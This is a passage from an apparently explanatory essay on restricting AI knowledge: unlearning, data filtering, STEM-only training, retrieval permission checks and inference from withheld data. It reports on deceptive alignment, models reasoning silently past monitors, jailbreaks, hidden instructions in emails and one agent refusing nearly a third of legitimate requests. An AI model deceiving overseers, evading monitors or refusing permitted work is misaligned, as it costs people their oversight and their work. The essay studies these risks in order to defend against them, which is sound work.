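The size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes whole neurons towards zero unless the wanted skill depends on them. Afterwards, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and brief retraining did not bring back the unwanted skill, however much they had pruned.

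They then tried the idea on a real language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, to turn it into a specialist in the programming language Python. Pruning the model and then retraining it on Python took less data than distillation and much less than training a model of the same size from scratch. However, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that scored as least relevant to Python. The network apparently has no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least this scoring method could not find one.

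Michaud and colleagues measured only how well the pruned models predicted Python, so nobody knows how much other knowledge the pruned models retained. Lee and colleagues' work on distillation gives some reason for concern, because they found that a model that keeps its old weights can quickly relearn a lost subject. Pruning takes the least compute of the ways to make a specialist model because it reuses weights that already contain the skill, but keeping those weights may also make it one of the least secure.

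The paper ends with a question about what a language model's general ability consists of. If it is a large collection of separate, task-specific mechanisms, a developer should in principle be able to copy out the ones a vaccine assistant needs. If it is one general method of reasoning, a specialist as good as the general model may have to contain most of that model.

### Keeping one field and forgetting the rest

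Sasaki and colleagues narrowed models with a method called Exclusive Unlearning. Ordinary unlearning uses a forget set, which is a set of examples of what the model should forget, and it often fails on dangers that set did not cover. Exclusive Unlearning needs only examples of what the model should keep.

For the rest, the method uses text that the model writes itself. Since a model's own output reflects what it knows, a large and varied sample should touch most of its knowledge. The training program then minimises

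loss = *λ* × (average log-probability the model gives to its own text) + (1 − *λ*) × (average prediction error on the text to keep).

The first part pushes the model towards giving every possible next token the same probability, so that a sensible continuation is no more likely than a random one. The second part is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen field, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. Sasaki and colleagues used 10,000 training steps, each with four texts written by the model itself. The models' own text produced more thorough forgetting than text from Wikipedia or from a large public collection.

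A model treated this way answers questions outside its field with near-random text. The researchers added a check that detects when the model's predictions are close to random and replaces the answer with a fixed refusal.

When the chosen field was medicine, the four models gave harmful answers to at most 0.3% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 10% to 53% before the method was applied. Unlearning from a list of 40,000 harmful examples worked well on plainly worded harmful questions, but the resulting models still answered 21% to 42% of the jailbreaks. Medical ability changed little. The largest model's multiple-choice average fell from 50.6% to 47.5%, and the other models' averages stayed within two points of the original. The method worked similarly for mathematics.

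As intended, the models also lost harmless abilities. The largest medical model's score on school-level arithmetic problems fell from 71% to 0.4%, so it might make mistakes if a nurse asked it to adjust a dose for a patient's weight.

The forgetting was also uneven. In the models' internal activity, harmful questions lay far from medical ones, and the models could no longer answer them. Many of the general questions they could still answer, such as school science questions about health or biology, lay close to medicine. But the harmful questions came from general collections for testing jailbreaks. A question about making a virus more dangerous would presumably lie much closer to medicine, and a vaccine assistant might still answer it for the same reason it still answers questions about diet. Exclusive Unlearning therefore seems well suited to removing dangers far from the permitted field,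 such as help with hacking, but poorly suited to removing dangers within it.

The method also doesn't protect an open-weight model. After fine-tuning on 400 examples of everyday instructions, a treated model answered about 40% of harmful requests. The examples came from a general collection with no special connection to harm, so a hospital could accidentally undo the safeguard while training the model to follow its house style. Sasaki and colleagues recommend the method only for models that nobody will fine-tune again.

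### Evo 2 and the dangers inside a field

A narrow model can still be dangerous if its one subject is hazardous. In 2025, the Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. Its training data included no chemistry textbooks, and it cannot hold a conversation. Biologists use it to predict the effects of mutations and to propose new sequences.

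Evo 2's developers recognised the risk and removed viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from the training data, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. In their tests, the model predicted the sequences of the excluded viruses poorly, as they had hoped.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, measured how well the omission withstood fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. The model then predicted human viruses it had not seen better than before, and better than a version fine-tuned on viruses of bacteria, so the gain did not come simply from further training on viruses. They also tested one ability relevant to misuse, using a virus that was absent from the fine-tuning data. The model scored 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning had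 restored some capability, but little that an attacker could rely on.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), by Wei, Che and colleagues, reports less reassuring results. Fine-tuning quickly restored some of the excluded knowledge. Even without fine-tuning, simple programs could read signs of relevant knowledge from the model's internal activity. Viruses use the machinery of the cells they infect, so a model trained on data about the cells may learn something about the viruses too. Leaving out the data made misuse harder but didn't remove all the relevant knowledge, because the remaining data was closely related to what was missing.

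### A system that knows nothing about people

For a misaligned system, the subjects worth leaving out are different. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that researchers should put more effort into AI that does not model people at all. They used "human model" to mean any part of a system that predicts how people think or behave, including what people will approve of.

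Their main argument is that people can check an AI system's work more reliably if the system has no model of them. Suppose a system designs a vaccine factory and engineers review the plans. If the system used only chemistry and engineering, the engineers' approval is largely independent evidence that the plans are good. If it also had a model of the engineers and searched for plans they would approve, their approval is weaker evidence, because the search could just as well have found a bad plan that looks good to them. The evidence gets weaker as the system's model of its reviewers improves. A system also needs some idea of how people think to deceive or manipulate them well.

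Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that models of humans are extremely useful. Most jobs people want done involve other people's wishes, and a system that doesn't know those wishes needs a complete specification of the task. They also noted that a system might form a model of humans without anyone intending it, from data that seems unrelated to people.

Evan Hubinger turned the idea into a training plan, which he called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a powerful system only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics, in an isolated environment, and use interpretability tools to check that it had not begun to model people. Hubinger was particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. A system would have no obvious reason to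 deceive its trainers if it did not know they existed.

Limited usefulness is a serious objection here too. STEM AI might design a new material, but it could not run a business or act as an assistant, and a company that restricted itself this way would leave those markets to competitors. Hubinger thought the plan's value would depend on how much people could achieve with scientific and technical advances alone.

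A scientific dataset also probably can't be free of information about people. People chose the problems, wrote the papers and made the mistakes. A programming language reflects what its designers found easy to read, and an engineering standard for door handles contains information about human hands. Bostrom's worry about a machine that sees only peptide chemistry applies more strongly to one that reads the whole of science. In addition, the language models of 2026 learn to reason largely from human writing, so a developer of STEM AI would have to give up the method that produced most of their ability.

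Some researchers have suggested smaller omissions. One is material on computer attack techniques. Many of the safeguards that contain AI agents are computer security measures, so a model that knows little about these techniques should find them harder to defeat. Another is text about the safeguards themselves, such as descriptions of how monitors and safety tests work, or detailed accounts of how an earlier system got past them. Without filtering, such accounts become training data for the next generation of models.

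Both suggestions have problems. Coding is one of the main reasons people pay for AI, and it is hard to separate from security. A capable model may also work out for itself that someone is probably monitoring it. Leaving out descriptions of safeguards would then help only with systems that could use such a description but couldn't manage without it.

### Text about how AI behaves

A language model also learns from its training data what AI systems are like. Science fiction, news reports and safety research contain many descriptions of AI that lies, seizes power or resists being switched off. Developers later train the model to act as an AI assistant, and some researchers suspect that it then draws on these descriptions. They use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that warnings about bad AI help to produce it.

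Tice, Radmard, O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), using models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*. One model learned from ordinary data and another from data without text about AI. For two more, the researchers added artificial documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave badly (for one model) or well (for the other). They then described situations to each model, told it that it was an AI, and asked it to choose between actions.

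The model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out text about AI lowered this to 31%, and adding stories of bad behaviour raised it to 51%. Adding stories of good behaviour lowered it much more than filtering did, to 9%. Training the models to be assistants then reduced these differences but did not remove them. The added stories lowered general ability by at most a few points.

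These experiments measure what a model chooses in a short written scenario, which may differ from what it does as an agent with real tools. But they are controlled comparisons of separately pretrained models, which are rare because they are expensive, and they support the basic claim that text about AI in the training data affects how a model behaves when it plays an AI.

This result weakens the case for restricting knowledge. A model trained without text about AI still has to infer how an AI should act, and models seem to do this better with good examples than with none. Unlike adding text, filtering can also make a model less useful to safety researchers, who increasingly use AI in their own work. A model trained without text about deceptive AI would be little help in studying it. Adding text looks like the better way to shape a model's tendencies, but filtering may still be useful for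 withholding practical details, such as how a particular monitor works, which a model could use whatever its tendencies.

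## Limiting what the system can look up

Filtering, unlearning, removable modules and narrow training all act on a model's weights, but they don't control what the model reads while it works. Even if the vaccine assistant has never seen a paper on enhancing viruses, a user can paste one into the conversation, or the assistant can find one with a search tool. So the developer has to decide what the assistant may look up as well as what it learns.

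Organisations that don't work with viruses face the same decision when they connect assistants to emails, contracts and personnel files. Most of this material wouldn't harm the public, but only a few people should see it.

### From question to answer

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), a team at Microsoft, describe retrieval for an email assistant in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*. It has four steps:

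1. A program converts each email and attachment into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning, and stores these lists in an index.
2. When the user makes a request, the program converts the request in the same way.
3. It finds the items in the index whose embeddings are closest to the request's and takes the best few.
4. It adds the text of those items to the context, and the model answers using both the request and the retrieved text.

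A separate program opens the mailbox and selects what the model reads, so an administrator can set limits that do not depend on the model's behaviour.

The simplest way to limit what an assistant can look up is to leave documents out of its index. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes two common ways to give different users different access. A company can build a separate index for each group, or it can keep one index, attach a list of permitted readers to each document, and search only the documents that the user may see. Separate indexes are easier to check, but a document that five groups may read has to be added to all five indexes.

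Databases need finer limits, because one record can mix public and private details. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates three decisions: whether the user may ask about this person or company at all, whether the user may see this area of the business, and which details the system should hide. A manager might be allowed to see an employee's job title but not their medical leave. The system has to check permissions before it offers a list of possible matches, since the names on the list may themselves be confidential.

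Public web pages don't have lists of permitted readers, so limits on web search are cruder. A developer can turn search off, allow only approved sites or block known sources of hazardous material. These limits work only when the developer runs the system, because someone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to any search tool.

A developer can also limit what one agent passes to another. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a main agent learns to give each helper only the access it needs for its part of the job. One task was to decide whether a reported change to a land boundary was justified. One helper read the satellite images, another the survey measurements and a third the legal definition of the boundary, and the main agent compared their findings. The agents completed the task with this narrower access, but this is a single example, and agents that each hold part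 of the evidence sometimes fail to pool it. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) adds that the system should record every transfer of access, so that investigators can trace a wrongful disclosure to all the later results that drew on it.

### Checking permission before the model reads

If the assistant can retrieve everything and is only instructed to keep confidential material from people who should not have it, secrecy depends on the model following its instructions, which is also the weakness of refusal training.

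*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such instructions work in 125 simulated office tasks. In each task, an assistant writes to a colleague, manager or client, using files that contain both facts the recipient needs and facts the recipient should not get. Depending on the model, the nine models tested revealed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information lowered its rate only from 27.8% to 21.3%, and also lowered the share of necessary information it passed on from 93.0% to 81.0%. When users listed files for the assistant to consult and did not remove the sensitive ones, the rate nearly doubled. The models in this test are now old, but greater ability may not solve the problem. Among three versions of GPT-4.1, the larger ones leaked more, which the researchers attribute partly to the larger models noticing more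 of what the files contained.

An agent that chooses its own searches can read protected records before confirming that it is allowed to. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, tested 11 recent models on pairs of simulated office tasks. Both tasks in a pair make the same request, but the company's records permit it in only one. For example, an agent asked to pay an invoice to a new recipient should confirm that someone has verified the recipient before it opens the confidential bank details. In the tasks where the request was not permitted, 78.3% of the violations were premature reads of protected records, mostly at the agent's first step. Google's Gemini 4 Neon made such reads in 34.3% of these tasks, although it then refused the forbidden action each time. A test of only the agent's final decision would have missed all of these violations. Zhao and Lin made the tasks harder in response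 to early trials, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary office work.

Filtering the answers also comes too late. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems and tested a filter that blocked copied wording. The filter eliminated long verbatim passages, but an attacker who could ask three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts, because a model can express a fact in other words. Leaving the permission decision to another AI model is also unsafe. *ARBITER* (2025), a filter of this kind, made the right decision 85% of the time.

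Bhatt and colleagues therefore want a conventional program to check the permissions of everyone involved before any text reaches the model. If Ana asks her assistant to draft a reply to Ben, it may use only documents that both of them can read, unless Ana agrees to share more. This also limits the damage from instructions an attacker has hidden in an email. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that checking only the user's identity does not stop such attacks, because the model may follow hidden instructions in a document the user is allowed to read. If the program has also checked the recipient's permissions, the instructions cannot make the model reveal a retrieved document that the recipient is not allowed to see.

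Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, applied a similar rule to an assistant that remembers past conversations. Each remembered item carries a list of the people who were present when the assistant learned it. The program admits an item to the context only if

*V* ⊆ *A*,

where *V* is the set of people in the current conversation and *A* is the set of people authorised to see the item. Suppose Ana and Ben discuss a failed trial with Ana's assistant, and Ana later tells it in private that she is looking for another job. When Ben next talks to the assistant, it can recall the trial but not the job search. If the assistant writes a summary that draws on both conversations, only people authorised to see both may see the summary. If the program cannot tell who is present, it admits only public items.

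In 10,000 simulated histories, no forbidden item entered any of 200,000 contexts, whereas ordinary retrieval let at least one into 82% of its contexts. The design rules out forbidden items, so this result mainly confirms that the program worked as intended. A more informative result is that the proportion of relevant, permitted facts among the top five results was 0.30 higher than with ordinary retrieval, because forbidden facts no longer took up places. The simulations deliberately included many similar facts about other people, and the gain would probably be smaller without them. The guarantee that forbidden items stay out depends on the system identifying people correctly and on every route from memory to the model passing through the check.

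### The open-book test

Permission checks work when the developer or an employer controls the documents. O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker supplies them.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers in the WMDP forget set. An expert should be able to answer each question without help, while a layperson should find it hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The researchers then tested their models both "closed-book", with the question alone, and "open-book", with the abstract as well.

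The filtered models did well on the open-book version. They could still understand the kind of paper that had been removed from their training data, so they fail the strictest of Casper's requirements for a scoped model, which is that it should provide little help even when given the relevant papers.

Unlike filtering, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text, often prevented models from answering even when the answer was in the abstract. The researchers also had success with a variant that disturbs the model's internal activity during training to bring out hidden abilities and train against them. Combining either treatment with filtering covered the weaknesses of both, because the model lacked the facts and could not easily use them when someone supplied them.

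However, none of the tested defences stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model on hazardous papers and then gave it the abstract. The owner of an open-weight model can do both. The combined defence is therefore more useful for a closed model, whose users can supply text but cannot freely change the weights.

How much this matters depends on what a model adds for someone who already has the papers. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues thought it would add little more than a search tool does. O'Brien had dropped that view by autumn 2026 because agents now do so much of the work after the search.

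The open-book test cannot settle the disagreement because its questions were easy for a layperson who had the abstract. A model that answers them has done nothing its user couldn't do. An attacker would want the model to compare hundreds of papers, identify which method failed and why, and plan the next step. A model with no background in virology might do this badly, or it might pick up enough background from the papers. To find out, researchers would have to give filtered agents a large library and a long task, using a harmless subject in place of the dangerous one.

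### A library for trusted users

The open-book test result also has a constructive use. In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could train it on filtered text and keep the dual-use papers in a separate database, which the model could search only for trusted users.

For the vaccine assistant, this would be an alternative to a removable virology module. Without retraining the model, the provider could add a new paper the same day, withdraw one that turned out to be too dangerous, and record who consulted which papers. Someone who stole the weights would not get the library. The provider could also divide the library so that a laboratory working on influenza vaccines could consult papers on influenza but not on smallpox.

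The arrangement has weaknesses too. Bhatt and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning gives a model a better command of a specialist field than retrieval does, so a virologist using the library might get a less expert assistant than a virology module would provide. Ordinary users can also get around the restriction by pasting in the papers themselves, many of which are on the public web. The provider could use circuit breaking to stop the model from using pasted papers, but that would also stop it from using the library. The provider would probably need two versions of the model, one for each kind of user.

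### Norms for personal information

A library for virologists can use a fairly simple rule about who may enter. Personal information needs a more flexible rule, because whether a fact should be shared depends on the purpose. A restaurant has reason to know about a patient's allergies, for instance, but not the rest of their medical history.

Many researchers working on this problem use contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. Whether a flow fits those norms depends on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist in confidence, but sending them to the patient's employer breaks the norms of medicine, even if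 the employer would find them useful.

Contextual integrity differs from the government's need-to-know rule, which allows access only if an authorised task requires the information. An insurer might need to know how often a customer goes to the gym to set an accurate price, but the customer gave those details to the gym for another reason. A system built only on need to know could approve that transfer, whereas contextual integrity would probably forbid it. The drawback of contextual integrity is that people disagree about norms, and nobody has written most of them down in a form a program could apply.

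### AirGapAgent

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, built an early assistant on this theory. They were concerned that when an assistant knows a great deal about its user and talks to an outside party, such as a restaurant's booking system, that party can invent a situation in which sharing the user's information would be appropriate. In one of their examples, aliens have invaded and the user must reveal their age to save the Earth.

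One solution uses two language models when an assistant deals with a stranger on a user's behalf. The first model receives the user's data and the task, such as "book a table", and selects the data that the task requires. It never sees anything the stranger writes. The second model talks to the stranger but has only the selected data, so a stranger who tricks it cannot get the rest. If the stranger makes a reasonable request for something else, the assistant can ask the user.

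The researchers tested this with 20 invented people, each described by 26 details such as diet, medication and religion. Gemini Ultra, a language model, labelled which details were appropriate to share in each task, and people reviewed the labels. The table shows how assistants based on the same model performed on the easier part of the test. "Useful answers" is the share of appropriate questions that the assistant answered correctly, and "protected" is the share of private details that it did not reveal.

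| Assistant | Useful answers, ordinary questions (%) | Protected, ordinary questions (%) | Useful answers, under attack (%) | Protected, under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with all the data | 98.9 | 94.4 | 98.2 | 45.2 |
| AirGapAgent | 88.7 | 97.2 | 87.3 | 96.7 |

A single manipulative question made the ordinary assistant reveal more than half of the private details, while AirGapAgent revealed almost none. AirGapAgent was about ten percentage points less useful, because the first model sometimes withheld a detail that the task required. With GPT-4, the drop on ordinary questions was less than one point.

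The method depends heavily on a precise description of the task. On the full set of details and tasks, average protection on ordinary questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6% when the researchers told the first model only the general area, such as "health" or "scheduling", instead of the particular errand. The labels were also debatable. For example, Gemini labelled holiday preferences as appropriate to reveal to a recruiter, on the grounds that an employer needs to plan shifts.

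Later work studies agents that carry out whole tasks rather than answer single questions. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tests agents that work across several applications, and describes an earlier test, AgentDAM, which checks whether web-browsing agents use or disclose private information that the task doesn't require. *Minim* (2026) applies the idea behind AirGapAgent to everything on a user's screen. A program on the user's own device removes what the task doesn't need before the agent sees the screen. Only about 12% of the elements remain, but much of what the program removes is clutter, so the restriction is less severe than it may seem. Its leakage score was 0.101, against 0.194 to 0.312 for general-purpose models told to do the same job, and it kept nearly as much of the content the task required (0.949 on a scale of 0 to 1, against 0.951 to 0.966).

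### When the permissions are wrong

Checking permissions does not help when the permissions are too generous. Bhatt and colleagues cite a November 2024 report that companies using Microsoft's Copilot, a workplace assistant, had found it could let staff read human-resources documents and the chief executive's emails. Copilot is designed to search only what each user already has permission to open, so the companies had probably given too many people access to those files.

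Mistakes in file permissions were often harmless before organizations had an AI assistant, because few employees would look through an obscure shared folder on the chance that it contained salaries. An assistant that searches every folder a user can open will find the salaries when that user asks an innocent question about pay.

The permissions recorded something like what the government calls a clearance, but nobody had judged whether each reader needed to know. RAND, a research institute, recommends in its security guidance for AI systems that organisations grant access to sensitive data only as needed. Doing this is slow for files that have accumulated over twenty years, and if a company connects an assistant first, employees may find wrongly shared files before the company does.

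The consequences are more lasting when a company fine-tunes a model on its files, because the model cannot check who is asking before it draws on its weights. Bhatt and colleagues propose a strict rule for such models. A model trained on a set of documents *D* may go to a group of users *U* only if

every user in *U* may read every document in *D*.

A model trained on all of a company's files might then have no permitted users. One trained only on files that everybody can read could be offered to all the staff, but it would contain little useful information. The company has to compromise by finding a large group of people who share access to a large set of documents. Finding the largest such combination is computationally hard, so the researchers use a shortcut. For each distinct list of permitted readers, they find all the documents that everyone on it can read, then add anyone else who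 can read all of those documents. They then choose the best of the resulting combinations. Microsoft offers customers a version of this method in Copilot Tuning.

The rule is safe but inflexible, since a single confidential document can exclude hundreds of people from a model. Other researchers have tried to make one model behave differently for different users. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains the model to reason about the user's permissions as part of answering, and *Permit* (2026) adjusts the model's internal activity to match them. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids assigning separate parts of the model to separate groups, on the grounds that confidential knowledge in existing models is so entangled with general ability that cutting it out would damage both. All three methods leave the knowledge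 in the weights, so they suit cases where an occasional leak is tolerable. A company with stricter needs can fine-tune on widely shared documents and use retrieval for the rest.

### What the limits cost

Restricting access reduces performance least when the system can apply an exact rule. Liu's memory program had a record of who was present at each conversation, and it lost none of the facts it was allowed to use. Performance drops more when the system has to judge what is sensitive or alters the text for everybody. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, one method reduced copying by discarding passages according to how closely they matched the question, but the score for overlap between the system's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.39 to 0.13. Replacing names and other identifying details with neutral terms made some systems up to 35% worse at finding the right documents.

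Caution can also lead agents to refuse legitimate requests. In Zhao and Lin's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rarely read protected records too early, but it refused or put off 31.8% of the requests it should have carried out. It often gave up before reaching the record that would have shown the request to be legitimate. Gemini 4 Neon, which read too freely, turned down only 7.3%. The two models tied for the best overall score, each handling both halves of a pair correctly about 60% of the time.

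Zhao and Lin wrote a second set of tasks, which they finalized before testing any model. Twelve of these involved protected records, and four models working unaided handled between 31% and 86% of the pairs correctly. When the researchers added a short list of the checks each task required, without the results of those checks, all four scored between 97% and 100%. Instructions this specific can therefore work very well. But someone must know in advance which checks apply to which records, and a company that knows this can usually have a program enforce them.

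## Working out what was withheld

A permission check controls which documents someone may open, but not what they work out from them. Permitted documents sometimes contain enough clues to reconstruct the contents of a withheld one. Security specialists use "inference" to mean deriving a withheld fact from permitted ones, and "aggregation" to mean combining items that are harmless separately but sensitive together. Governments and database designers struggled with both problems for decades before AI developers faced them.

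### When a list becomes a secret

Under the Obama administration's classification order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals an additional association or relationship that itself meets the standards for classification.

This rule is hard to apply. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter by the classification specialist Arvin Quist, cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one American missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret. Someone who has listed 23 silos, or 498, cannot tell whether the list is secret. The staff who apply classification guides may not choose a cutoff themselves, because that would be a new classification decision, which only specially authorised officials may make.

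Quist thought officials should leave simple lists of open items unclassified, because an adversary who can obtain every item can also make the list. He added that releasing an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so releasing any number of them does none either. This second argument assumes that damage adds up item by item, which people worried about aggregation deny. A full list of silo locations is very useful to someone planning to destroy all the silos, even though any one location is of little use.

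His first argument leads to a rule that the US Department of Energy already used, sometimes called the keystone principle. If the whole picture is secret, at least one piece needed to complete it must be secret too. Officials should find and protect that piece, rather than leave all the pieces open and classify the assembled picture.

For several years, the Defense Department published indexes of the titles of its technical reports. The titles were unclassified even when the reports were not. The department then began to classify the indexes, arguing that the titles together revealed the direction of military research. In a 1976 Freedom of Information Act case, a federal court ordered it to release every unclassified entry. That covered all the titles, so the department released the whole index.

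The keystone principle is a useful test for the developer of a vaccine assistant. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed documents that resembled papers on hazardous biology. Such a filter can remove a dangerous-looking document that adds nothing to what textbooks contain, and it can miss a harmless-looking one that contains a fact someone would need to work out what was withheld.

Quist also distinguished lists that a clerk could make from compilations in which an expert has chosen the items or commented on them. He accepted that the government might need to classify the expert compilations, because the expert has added information. The distinction made sense when expert attention was scarce. An AI system that reads a thousand open papers can select and interpret the material itself, so anyone who has the papers may get something close to an expert's compilation.

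### The mosaic theory

American lawyers call this idea the mosaic theory. As David Pozen defined it, items of little or no use by themselves can "take on added significance when combined with other items". Government agencies use the theory to refuse requests for documents. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the Justice Department refused to publish the names of people it had detained, arguing that a full list could show terrorists how the investigation was going. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in 2003.

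In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), Pozen called the theory "essentially valid" but criticised how agencies had applied it. He found their claims often unfalsifiable and open to abuse, and wanted judges to examine them more closely. In *The Mosaic Theory* (2010), Jaffer observed that nobody disputes the theory as a fact about the world, but that governments usually present it as an argument. Judges have great difficulty testing that argument because they cannot see the picture the agency describes, and the adversary it describes may not exist.

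The mosaic theory would justify removing almost anything from training data. Cell biology, statistics and basic laboratory technique can all contribute to something dangerous, but developing any vaccine also requires them. Developers, unlike judges, can test whether the disputed material adds to the danger. They can train one model with it and another without it and measure the difference, although training such pairs is expensive.

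### One salary from two totals

Databases offer a simpler case, because a program can check exactly what follows from the permitted answers. Suppose Ana's laboratory has 12 staff, and its payroll database gives total pay for groups of five or more people but never for individuals. Ben asks two questions:

total pay of all 12 staff = $960,000

total pay of the 11 staff who joined before 2026 = $889,000

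Suppose Ben learns the total pay of all staff and the total pay of those who joined before 2026. If he knows that Ana is the only person who joined in 2026, he can subtract the second total from the first and learn that she earns $71,000. Both totals have ordinary uses. A manager needs the first for the budget and the second to see whether the pay of established staff has kept up with prices.

The administrator might respond by refusing any question about a group that differs from an earlier group by fewer than five people. Ben can get around this with three questions. The laboratory has six scientists, and seven people work on the ground floor: Ana and the six staff who are not scientists. Then

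scientists + ground floor − all staff = $510,000 + $521,000 − $960,000 = $71,000.

Every group has at least six members, and any two groups differ by at least five people. Only Ana belongs to both of the smaller groups, so adding those two groups' salary totals counts her salary twice and everyone else's once. Subtracting the total for all staff leaves her salary.

Each answer is an equation in 12 unknown salaries. A safe database has to keep a record of every total it has given out and check whether some combination of them isolates one person's salary. Twelve independent totals would reveal all the salaries, so the database could never give more than eleven, regardless of how many people asked or why. It would have to count everyone's questions together, since Ben and a colleague could share their answers. It would also have to rely on guesses about what people already knew, since Ben could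 subtract his own salary from a total for Ana and himself to find hers, while a stranger could not work out either salary from that total.

Blocking every such inference therefore means refusing many questions that are useful and harmless on their own, and more of them over time. Database designers partly avoided this by making the answers slightly wrong. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003) that if a database holds one secret yes-or-no fact about each of *n* people and answers many questions about totals, a user can reconstruct nearly all the facts unless the errors are at least of the order of √*n*. For 10,000 people, that means errors of around 100.

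Although a statistician can usually work with such random errors, a vaccine researcher cannot work with an assistant that adds them to its instructions. A language model also cannot be audited the way a payroll database can, because nobody can write down everything that follows from a shelf of biology textbooks.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, American officials wanted to know how far secrecy would stop other countries from developing nuclear weapons. Four countries had already tested one when the Livermore laboratory in California, which designed nuclear weapons for the United States, began an experiment to see what it would take for an "Nth" country to design its own.

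Livermore hired physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in May 1964, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. The physicists could use only published material. When they needed a test result, they described the experiment in writing, and laboratory staff sent back an answer. By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a weapon design. The heavily censored *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* indicates that the laboratory's weapons experts judged it credible.

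A few trained people had thus worked out one of the most closely guarded secrets of the time from material in a library, though they had two advantages the library did not supply. They knew that a solution existed, so they could treat a dead end as their own mistake rather than a physical limit. The laboratory also answered their test requests with something close to real measurements, which corrected their theory. A government repeating the work would have had to build the means to run such tests.

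The physicists designed a weapon but did not build one. For most countries the harder task has been obtaining the nuclear material, which can't be done by reading. The experiment is therefore a reason to rely less on secrecy about designs and more on controlling materials and equipment.

### Models that connect the dots

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues tested whether a language model can make this sort of inference from its training data. They wanted to know whether, if dangerous knowledge were censored from that data, a model could still infer it from hints scattered across many remaining documents.

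In the best-known experiment from "Connecting the Dots" (Treutlein et al., 2024), researchers fine-tuned models on statements of the distance between known cities and an unknown one, called City 50337. A single distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around the known one. A second distance leaves at most two points where the circles cross, and a third is normally enough to identify the right one. No training document named the city or gave more than one distance, so a filter searching for the name would have found nothing to remove.

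After this training, the researchers asked the model about City 50337 without showing it the distances. It could often answer that the city was Paris and use that fact to answer further questions, such as which country the city is in. The models also worked out how biased a coin was from individual tosses, and described a mathematical function after seeing only pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5, but neither was reliable, and smaller models did especially badly when the hidden pattern was complicated.

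In the city experiment, the models did this without writing out any intermediate steps, so a monitor would have seen only the answer. A reader who commented on Casper's essay had hoped that a model lacking a dangerous fact would have to reason towards it in text that a monitor could read.

Researchers later found limits to this silent reasoning. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts placed in separate documents, such as who was married to whom and where each person was born. The models could not say where someone's spouse was born unless they wrote out the intermediate step. They could sometimes answer without writing it out when one of the two facts was real and already familiar. At the start of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported that the newest models were much better at combining real facts silently, answering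 many two-step questions and some three-step ones.

A dangerous protocol has far more steps than that, so for now a model would probably have to write down most of its reasoning. This helps the developer of a closed model, who can read the text, but it doesn't help with an open-weight model, because the person running it would want the reasoning written out.

*UnUnlearning*, by Ilia Shumailov, Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2024), describes a related weakness in unlearning, which is that the forgotten knowledge may follow from more basic knowledge the model still has. Suppose a developer makes a model forget tigers but leaves it with cats, stripes and the colour orange. A user who writes that a tiger is a large orange cat with black stripes has restored most of what the model lost, and the model can then reason about tigers as if it had never forgotten them. The argument is theoretical and applies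 however well the unlearning works, even if the developer retrains the model from scratch without any mention of tigers.

To close the gap, the developer would have to remove cats and stripes too, along with everything that depends on them. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that unlearning cannot replace filters on a model's inputs and outputs. The open-book results in *Deep Ignorance* support this conclusion, since filtered models readily used an abstract they were given. A user can also work out what was withheld by combining harmless answers from many questions or several models.

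### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

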